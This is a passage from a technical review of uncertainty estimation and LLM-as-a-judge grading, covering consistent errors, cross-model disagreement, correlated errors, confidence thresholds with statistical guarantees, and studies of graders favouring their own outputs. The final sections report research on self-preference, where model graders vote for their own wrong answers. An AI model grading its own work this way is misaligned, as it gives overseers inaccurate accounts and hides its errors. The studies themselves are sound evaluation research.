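To compare detection, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four mid-sized models, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers. The errors were all consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models and two question sets.

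| Score | Black-box access enough? | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | yes | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Average token probability | no | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | no | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | no | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing at separating correct answers from consistent errors, which follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. Its samples all agree, so a correct answer can match that agreement but never exceed it, however well the samples are compared. If 10% of the correct answers have a sample that disagrees, the AUROC is 0.45.

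Self-assessment still gave some information about consistent errors, but much less than about other errors, probably because the model checks an answer with the same knowledge that produced it. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" every time, and will probably also call that answer correct. Checking should help more when the model can use a different method, such as putting the solution back into an equation. Even the classifier with access to internal states lost 0.10, so the signs of a consistent error seem to be weak inside the model too. A further problem with BSDetector is that its usual weights give a unanimous answer a score of at least 0.70, however the model grades it.

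### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. As *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as ambiguous questions, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce.

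The boundary depends on what the model is given. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of two classes that overlap when described by one feature but may separate when a second is added. Similarly, "Who was US president in 1881?" has three correct answers (Hayes, Garfield and Arthur), but giving an exact date usually leaves only one.

The classic Bayesian approach treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain and splits the total uncertainty about an answer $y$ to a question $x$ into two terms:

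$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[y \mid x, \theta]\bigr] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over answers. The first, aleatoric term is the average spread for a single setting of the parameters. The second, epistemic term measures how much the answers depend on the setting. Sampling from one model keeps the parameters fixed, so it gives no information about the second term.

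In practice, the first term captures more than ambiguity, because samples also vary when a model is guessing. Variation among the answers therefore signals uncertainty, but doesn't show whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. Repeated sampling also fails to detect missing knowledge when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Agreement between samples can also miss ambiguity. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous question, so uncertainty scores are lower for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers. Questions with many valid answers caused the opposite problem, because the samples differed even when all of them were right. In the example above, a model that always answers "Garfield" gets full agreement, while one that alternates between the three presidents gets a low confidence score even though all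 its answers are correct.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate signal for ambiguity improved the prediction of errors from uncertainty scores for every model and dataset tested. However, the predictors needed training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many tasks don't have.

### Testing the consistency hypothesis

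Agreement can still be useful if consistent errors are a minority. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned the assumption behind agreement scores into three statements that a statistical test can check:

- **Sim-Correct:** correct samples resemble other correct samples more than incorrect samples do.
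- **Sim-Separate:** correct samples resemble each other more than incorrect samples resemble each other.
- **Sim-Any:** correct samples resemble the other samples, right or wrong, more than incorrect samples do.

Only Sim-Any leads directly to a confidence score, because the other two require knowing which samples are correct. If $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between samples $j$ and $k$ for the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1, Sim-Any compares the sets

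$$S^C = \{s_{jk} : j \text{ correct},\ k \neq j\}, \qquad S^I = \{s_{jk} : j \text{ incorrect},\ k \neq j\}$$

The hypothesis is that $S^C$ has the higher mean. The researchers tested this with a one-sided t-test and counted it as confirmed when the p-value was at most 0.05. Because a single question often provides too little data, they also pooled questions into groups and measured the share of groups that passed the test.

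The researchers drew 30 samples per prompt, five at each of six temperatures. The eight datasets covered question answering, news summaries and the translation of questions into database queries in SQL. On average, all three statements held on every dataset. They held least strongly for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. They also held less strongly for an SQL model fine-tuned on the task than for a general coding model. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied.

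The hypothesis describes averages and can easily fail on a single question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Xiao and colleagues had to pool five or six questions per group before 60% of the groups passed. The tests also overstate the evidence somewhat, because similarities that involve the same sample are not independent. For answers and summaries, the study defined both similarity and correctness mainly by word overlap, so correct samples resemble each other partly because of those definitions. The SQL results avoid the word-overlap problem, because the researchers ran each query and compared its result with the right one. Average similarity to the other samples reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the SQL dataset Spider, so agreement also works beyond question answering.

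### Total uncertainty: comparing a model with its peers

A user can't sample alternative parameters for a commercial model, but can ask other models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between models to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the group tried more complex approaches, but taking models from different companies worked best.

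Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the answers of the target model and $q^{(i)}_1, \dots, q^{(i)}_n$ those of comparison model $i$, with $m$ comparison models in all. The similarity $s$ between two answers is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The method calculates

$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k} s(r_j, r_k), \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i,j,k} s\bigl(r_j, q^{(i)}_k\bigr)$$

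$U_{\text{own}}$ is the target's disagreement with itself, which the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic part is the gap $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$, which is large when the target's answers resemble each other much more than they resemble the comparison models' answers. Adding the two parts cancels $U_{\text{own}}$, leaving $U_{\text{total}}$, the average difference between the target's answers and those of the comparison models.

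The gap can be negative, so it is not a pure measure of ignorance. Suppose the target answers "Paris" in six of ten samples and "Lyon" in four, while one other model always answers "Paris". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, the disagreement among the target's samples is 0.48 and total uncertainty is 0.40, so the gap is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from the target with two answers from each of the five models. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five targets.

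| Task | Own disagreement | Gap alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| NQ-Open (real search queries) | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
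| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

Total uncertainty ranked answers better than the model's own disagreement on all ten tasks. Across all models and tasks pooled, its AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.707 for own disagreement. Two of the three largest gains were on CoQA and WMT16, where the models got 91% to 97% of the prompts right, so those gains are based on only three to nine wrong answers per model. The gain on HotpotQA is better evidence because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers.

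The method also helps identify errors that a model repeats. Among the 5% of answers with the least own disagreement, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 samples from the same model raised the average AUROC of own disagreement only from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models reached 0.89. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because two answers from each model gave 0.87 in this comparison but 0.82 in the main results.

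Comparing a model with weaker ones can make its confidence scores worse. Total uncertainty performed worse than the model's own disagreement in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of those involved Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, but using total uncertainty there lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because the other models disagreed with many of its correct answers.

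The method also works best when correct answers look alike. If a task allows many good answers, the models' answers differ even when all of them are right. On SimpleQA, whose short factual answers suit the method better, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What a weaker model can add

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how much a better analysis of one model's samples could improve confidence scores. They took ten samples per question, used an NLI model to estimate how strongly each one entailed every other, and trained a neural network to predict errors from these estimates. Because the network had access to correctness labels, its performance approximates the best that any score based on self-agreement could achieve. The best existing methods performed nearly as well.

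Also comparing the answers with a second model's answers raised this limit, even when the second model was weaker. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. A simple weighted average of the two kinds of disagreement achieved nearly all the possible improvement. A weak second model worked best with a moderate weight, because too much weight made the results worse. Wang and Zhang describe this finding in their review, but none of the 24 methods they tested uses a second language model.

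To save money, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when self-agreement is neither very high nor very low. The savings are modest, since the method still had to consult Llama 3 70B on 72% to 87% of the questions to keep 95% of the improvement. Hamidieh and colleagues object that the method accepts answers with very high self-agreement, which include the consistent errors. A user worried about these errors should therefore send at least some unanimous answers to the second model.

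### When two models make the same mistake

A second model can't reveal a mistake that it also makes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

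Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's consistent errors. The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which allow more possible wrong answers.

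An invented example shows how shared errors affect error detection. Models A and B answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Both get 75% right and always repeat their answers, so self-agreement detects errors no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A's answer counts as suspicious whenever B's answer differs. In the first case, B's errors are independent of A's. In the second, B is wrong on two-thirds of the questions A gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time, as on Helm.

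| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B agrees | 675 | 800 |
| A right, B disagrees | 225 | 100 |
| A wrong, B right | 225 | 100 |
| A wrong, B wrong in a different way | 50 | 80 |
| A wrong, B gives the same wrong answer | 25 | 120 |
| Share of A's errors detected | 92% | 60% |
| Accuracy when both agree | 96% | 87% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.74 |

In the second case, total uncertainty would be 0 for the 120 shared errors, as it would be for correct answers the models agree on. The second model still helps, and it raises fewer false alarms than in the first case. But anyone who assumes the models' errors are independent would expect 25 undetected mistakes instead of 120.

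Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. *CoE* (2026) measures the uncertainty of a group of models by adding their average semantic entropy to the divergence of each model from the group's average. Both parts are 0 if every model always gives the same wrong answer.

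Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, all of which the 37 tested models had failed. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and some of this agreement came from flawed questions.

A second model's accuracy may matter more than its model family. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on a second model's internal states while it read Qwen2.5 7B's answers, and combined them with a classifier trained on the 7B model's own states. On consistent errors in science questions, the 7B model's states alone gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 if it was another Qwen model and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. With models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, the figures were 0.869 for Qwen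 and 0.879 for Llama. A black-box user can't train such classifiers, but can take questions with known answers, collect the first model's consistent errors and count how many each candidate second model repeats.

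## GPT-4 as grader: using confidence to decide which grades to trust

Chen and Mueller also used BSDetector to score grades given by GPT-4. Each score measures confidence in the grade, not in the answer being graded. They used the scores to choose which grades a person should check and, separately, which to throw away.

### How good the grades were

Text-Davinci-003 answered 600 TriviaQA questions. GPT-4 saw each question and answer, without the answer key, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

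| | GPT-4 marks it correct | GPT-4 marks it incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 408 | 10 | 418 |
| Answer is wrong | 88 | 94 | 182 |

GPT-4's grade was correct for 502 answers, or 83.7%. It marked 97.6% of the right answers as right but only 51.6% of the wrong ones as wrong, so it overstated Text-Davinci-003's accuracy, passing 82.7% of the answers when only 69.7% were right.

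The other test used 600 summaries that people had already rated. GPT-4 read the article and the summary and chose one of four ratings.

| Rating | Human ratings | GPT-4's ratings | Same summary, same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 87 | 58 |
| Fair | 161 | 114 | 52 |
| Good | 225 | 380 | 170 |
| Excellent | 114 | 19 | 7 |

GPT-4's rating matched the human rating for only 287 summaries. GPT-4 rarely chose "Excellent", perhaps because the prompt reserved it for summaries that are hard to improve. It overrated many weak summaries and underrated many excellent ones, but these errors nearly cancelled out in the averages, which were 2.55 for GPT-4 and 2.59 for humans on a scale of 1 to 4. The averages alone would therefore make GPT-4 look like a better grader than it was.

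### Checking the least confident grades first

A team that can have people check only some of GPT-4's grades can start with those that have the lowest confidence and keep the rest as they are. On both data sets, Chen and Mueller found that checking grades in this order gave more accurate results than checking the same number at random. They used the existing labels in place of human reviewers, so their experiment doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

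The results appear only as curves, but the counts show how many checks could be saved by checking grades in a good order. On TriviaQA, 100 random checks would find about 16 of the 98 wrong grades and raise accuracy from 83.7% to 86.4%, while 98 checks in a perfect order would find them all.

### Dropping the least confident fifth

Without reviewers, a team can leave the least confident grades out of the average. Chen and Mueller tested this by drawing 500 answers, removing the 20% with the lowest confidence and evaluating the remaining 400 grades. They repeated this 500 times and also removed a random 20% as a control. On TriviaQA, confidence-based removal consistently gave an accuracy of 1.0. On the summaries, it consistently lowered the error, but only slightly. The errors they plot range from about 0.62 to 0.76.

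Chen and Mueller describe the outcome as the deviation between GPT-4's average score for the remaining answers and the human average for all 500. The TriviaQA counts rule out that description. Dropping a fifth of the 600 grades removes 120, and even if all 120 were passes, 376 of the remaining 480 grades (78.3%) would still be passes, well above the true 69.7%. The accuracy of 1.0 must therefore be the share of remaining grades that were right. The results for summaries also support this reading, because the squared difference between the two averages is only about 0.001, while the mean squared error of the individual ratings is 0.707.

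On this reading, the TriviaQA result is remarkably good. If all 98 wrong grades were among the 120 with the lowest scores, the AUROC was at least 0.956. When BSDetector scored answers to TriviaQA questions, its highest AUROC was 0.828. GPT-4 is stronger than the two models used in that test, but a gap this large needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Even perfect removal would not fix the average, as three ways of dropping grades from the same 600 show.

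| Grades dropped | Wrong grades left | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 of 600 | 82.7% |
| All 98 wrong grades and 22 correct passes | 0 of 480 | 80.4% |
| 120 correct passes | 98 of 480 | 78.3% |

In the middle row every remaining grade is right, but the pass rate is still almost 11 points too high. Most of GPT-4's errors were wrong answers that it passed, so removing those errors also removes wrong answers from the set. The bottom row has the worst grades, but its pass rate is closest to the truth because the lost correct passes partly offset the undeserved ones. A close match between two averages is therefore weak evidence that the grades are good. Dropping grades also makes it harder to compare two models, because their scores then cover different questions.

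Human review avoids this problem because every answer stays in the average.

### Correcting the average instead

If the goal is an accurate average, a team can keep all the grades and correct for the grader's known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing. Let $\hat p$ be the pass rate, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the grader passes and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is

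$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For GPT-4 on TriviaQA this gives $(0.827 + 0.516 - 1)/(0.516 + 0.976 - 1) \approx 0.697$, the true value. The match is exact only because the error rates come from the same 600 answers. In practice, they have to come from a separate human-labelled set, which adds uncertainty.

With this grader, the extra uncertainty is large. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate the error rates, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points for the corrected accuracy. Even with unlimited GPT-4 grades, the interval would be about ±7. Averaging 200 human labels from a random sample, without using GPT-4, would give about ±6, so a grader that misses half of the wrong answers would add nothing here.

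The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the grader separates right from wrong answers. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.49 for GPT-4 here. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring $J$ on one model's answers and reusing it for another's. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing error rates across models can make the weaker model look better, with a confidence interval that seems conclusive. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values.

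Confidence scores can still help with the average if they decide how likely a person is to check each item. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, give every item some chance $\pi_i$ of review, higher when the model's stated confidence suggests an error. With $\hat H_i$ for the model's label, $H_i$ for the human one, and $\xi_i = 1$ if a person checks the item and 0 if not, the simplest version of their estimate is

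$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat H_i + (H_i - \hat H_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4 passes four wrong answers, each with a 25% chance of review, and a person checks one of them. The three unchecked answers contribute 1 each. The checked one contributes $1 - 4 = -3$, because its correction is weighted to cover similar unchecked answers too. The total is 0, which is the true number of correct answers. This weighting makes the average right in expectation even when the model's labels are biased. It fails if the team checks only the lowest-confidence grades, because high-confidence errors then have no chance of review.

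Gligorić and colleagues tested the full method, which also tunes how much the model's labels count, on texts that GPT-4o had labelled for politeness, political bias or stance on global warming. With 500 human labels, its estimates were as precise as those from 650 to 2,100 human labels alone, depending on the task. On global warming, where GPT-4o agreed best with the human labels, using only its labels still gave the wrong direction for the estimated effect of words such as "expert" and "proven".

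### Thresholds with a guarantee

Individual grades sometimes matter more than their average, for example when a developer uses them as training labels. The developer then needs a confidence threshold above which few grades are wrong. Choosing a threshold because it worked on a labelled sample is unreliable, since it may have worked on that sample by luck.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold with a statistical test. Their grader compares two responses and predicts which one people prefer. The user sets the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance $\delta$ that the threshold fails to meet it. The test uses about 500 human-labelled pairs. If $n$ of them score above a threshold and the grader is wrong on $k$ of those, the highest error rate still compatible with the data is

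$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors among $n$ grades if each is wrong with probability $R$. The program starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step until $\hat R^{+}$ exceeds $\alpha$, then keeps the last threshold that passed. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, a threshold that accepts 200 grades passes if at most 14 of them (7%) are wrong. The limit is below 10% because a sample can, by chance, have a lower error rate than the true one. A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 grades can't pass even if none of them are wrong.

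Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score with a method they call simulated annotators. They prompt the grader five times, each time with five example judgements from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it gives each response. For GPT-4-turbo on a set of chat responses, this method had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the plain token probability and 0.550 for stated confidence. Most of the gain over token probability seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging the results, and may have little to do with simulating people, since examples with random labels reached 0.705.

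To save money, a cheap model grades each pair first and passes it to a stronger model only when its own confidence is too low. The table shows the results for summaries when the target is 90% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs graded | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo grades everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
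| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in turn, tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The observed-error threshold missed the target in about half of the splits. The tested thresholds met it in 90.8% of splits, consistent with the 90% minimum guaranteed by setting $\delta = 0.1$, and allowed almost as many pairs to be graded. The ungraded pairs were also harder for people. In a similar experiment with chatbot responses, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on ungraded pairs, compared with 90.2% on graded ones.

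Five simulated annotators are hard to justify on cost. With a target of 85% on the chatbot responses, they let the three models grade 63.2% of the pairs at 2.8 times the price of asking GPT-4 once about every pair. A single simulated annotator covered 60.9%, at about two-thirds of that price.

A newer method accepts more grades by offering a weaker promise. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, require the accepted grades in the labelled set to satisfy

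$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (E_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

where $E_i$ is 1 for a wrong grade and 0 for a right one. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a threshold that accepts 200 grades may now include 19 errors instead of 14. But the 10% limit holds only on average over many possible labelled sets, so a developer with one unlucky set can exceed it. Jung and colleagues' limit holds for at least 90% of such sets.

SCOPE also runs the grader twice on each pair, with the responses in opposite order, because graders often favour a response for its position. If the grader gives response A a 0.95 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, which the method treats as very uncertain. Across four open models and three data sets, this score reached AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.822, while stated confidence was no better than guessing (0.450 to 0.502).

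Black-box users can't get these token-probability scores, but the threshold tests work with any confidence score. They can instead show the grader the two responses in both orders and check whether it picks the same one each time. This check reached 0.656 to 0.768 in the same experiments. The guarantee still holds with a weaker score, but more pairs are left ungraded.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a grader for choosing among more than two responses. The grader first returns a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the response people prefer. It then names a single winner only if a second test supports the choice.

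*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), by the team behind SCOPE, is the closest successor to the TriviaQA experiment. It describes a method for grading factual answers as right or wrong without an answer key. When the grader is too uncertain, the program searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the grader is still uncertain, it gives no grade. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers the grader Qwen3-14B could grade under different limits on the error rate.

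| Questions | 10% limit | 20% limit | 20% limit, no web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 86% | 35% |
| NQ-Open | 5% | 81% | 14% |

Web search helped most where the grader's knowledge was weakest, although it lowered the grader's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases. Stricter limits reduce the share of answers the grader can handle. With a 5% limit, the same grader could handle only 21% of the TriviaQA answers.

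The average error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of grader, answering model and question set. But the guarantee strictly covers only thresholds fixed in advance, while the main results come from a search over many pairs of thresholds. The paper also reports a more conservative version that corrects for this. The guarantee also limits only disagreement with a 7-billion-parameter model, which judged whether answers were correct by comparing them with the answer key.

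All these guarantees also require labelled examples that resemble the answers to be graded. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this requirement by setting the thresholds on responses from some chatbots and grading responses from others. The thresholds still met the target more than 90% of the time. But a guarantee about accepted grades does not ensure that an average computed from them alone is accurate. In the earlier example, the accepted grades were all correct, yet they gave a pass rate of 80.4% instead of 69.7%.

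### Is grading easier than answering?

Using a model as a grader makes most sense if it can judge answers that it could not have produced. The TriviaQA results can't show whether GPT-4 does this. GPT-4 graded 83.7% of Text-Davinci-003's answers correctly, and 69.7% of those answers were right. But the second figure isn't GPT-4's own accuracy on the questions, and a grader that marked every answer correct would also have scored 69.7%.

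Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared a model's ability to answer questions with its ability to choose among its own answers. The model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them all and picked one as the best. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, its picks were not significantly more accurate than random picks from the same answers. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B's picks were 20.2% accurate, compared with 37.1% for random picks, while Llama 2 70B's were 56.4% accurate, compared with 53.2%.

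A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero, and several of the larger models had small gains. The test is also hard, because the wrong answers are mistakes the model itself treated as plausible.

How the model checks its answers also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports how much models gained on GSM8K's maths problems by filtering their own answers. In relative terms, Qwen1.5 14B did 6.1% worse when it gave its verdict directly and 1.8% better when it reasoned step by step first. The 72-billion-parameter version improved with both methods, by 4.6% and 3.4% respectively.

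Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that there are several kinds of gap between producing and checking answers. For computational problems, checking a solution can take much less work than finding one. In matters of taste, a model may prefer better writing than it can produce, but nobody can measure this objectively. For facts, the gap is like the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list.

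Researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. Similarly, the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could recognise some older share prices and basketball scores that they could not recall, but they could both recognise and recall well-documented recent events. Their recall of lottery numbers, which few texts repeat, never fully caught up with their recognition.

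So a grader can recognize correct answers that it doesn't give itself, at least when someone else supplies them. But Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer had become false, and this is often missing from news about real changes too. A grader with this weakness will pass outdated answers. If it does so in every sample, agreement will give those grades high confidence, and neither reviewing nor dropping the least confident grades will catch the mistake.

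## Whether models favour their own answers when they grade

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve the higher grade. In Chen and Mueller's TriviaQA test, GPT-4 marked almost half of the wrong answers as correct, but another model had written them, so self-preference cannot explain these errors. In BSDetector, a model answers follow-up questions about its own answer, so self-preference may distort its judgement further.

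### Recognising and preferring its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote which. They asked in one prompt which summary was better, and in another which one the model had written. The probabilities of the replies gave a score for self-preference from the first prompt and for self-recognition from the second. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

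GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy and preferred them more than their quality seemed to justify. Human annotators chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%, but GPT-4 preferred its own much more strongly.

Models were much worse at recognising their own summaries when shown only one summary. On average, GPT-4 gave a 3.9% probability that it had written its own summaries and a 19.5% probability that it had written Llama 2's.

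To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models did so with over 90% accuracy, and their self-preference also rose. Across all the fine-tuned versions, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear. Graders did not generally prefer the retrained models' summaries to the old ones (an average score of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference), which counts against the possibility that training had made the summaries both better and easier to recognise. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

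The fine-tuning results could have a simpler explanation. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of the summaries, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. A model trained to choose by length may keep doing so regardless of the prompt, which would move its recognition and preference scores together even if it didn't recognise its own summaries. The researchers write that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

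### Three reasons for a high grade

A model may give its own answer a high grade because the answer is better. The same error that led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to grade that answer as correct. Or it may favour its own text, either because it recognises the text or because the style is familiar.

An answer key identifies the cases where the grader's answer was better. To separate the effect of a mistaken belief from that of authorship or style, an experimenter can replace the grader's wrong answer with the same wrong answer from another model and keep the competing answer unchanged. Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 25, and the grader prefers its own answer of 40 in 70% of trials. If it also prefers another model's 40 in 70% of trials, the mistaken belief explains the whole preference. If the figure drops to 50%, the 20-point difference comes from authorship or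 style. If the other model had answered 45 instead, the figure could also drop because the grader doesn't believe that the answer is 45.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used an answer key to measure how much of models' preference for their own answers is justified. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks that come with tests (MBPP+).

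Stronger models voted for themselves more often, and most of these votes were right. On the MATH500 problems where only one of the two answers was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were correct. However, when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

The two results are consistent because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a grader answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly and votes for its own answer on 92 of those 95. On the five it got wrong, it votes for its own answer four times. Then 92 of its 96 votes for itself are correct (96%), but it still votes for its wrong answers 80% of the time. Those four votes might hardly affect a comparison of two models' average scores, but anyone relying on the grader to find its own mistakes would miss most of them.

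Chen and colleagues call a model's vote for its own wrong answer "harmful self-preference". Such votes do harm whatever their cause, but they could be explained simply by the model mistaking its answer for a correct one. A model that made an error in a derivation will often judge the result correct when it rereads it. This explanation also fits the finding that models voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first, and least often when they had been trained to reason at length. The relative improvement was larger in maths and programming, where a grader can redo the work, than on MMLU, where grading depends mostly on recalling a fact.

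### Another model's wrong answer as the control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison with another model's wrong answers. They repeated four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al., with 16 models and nine datasets.

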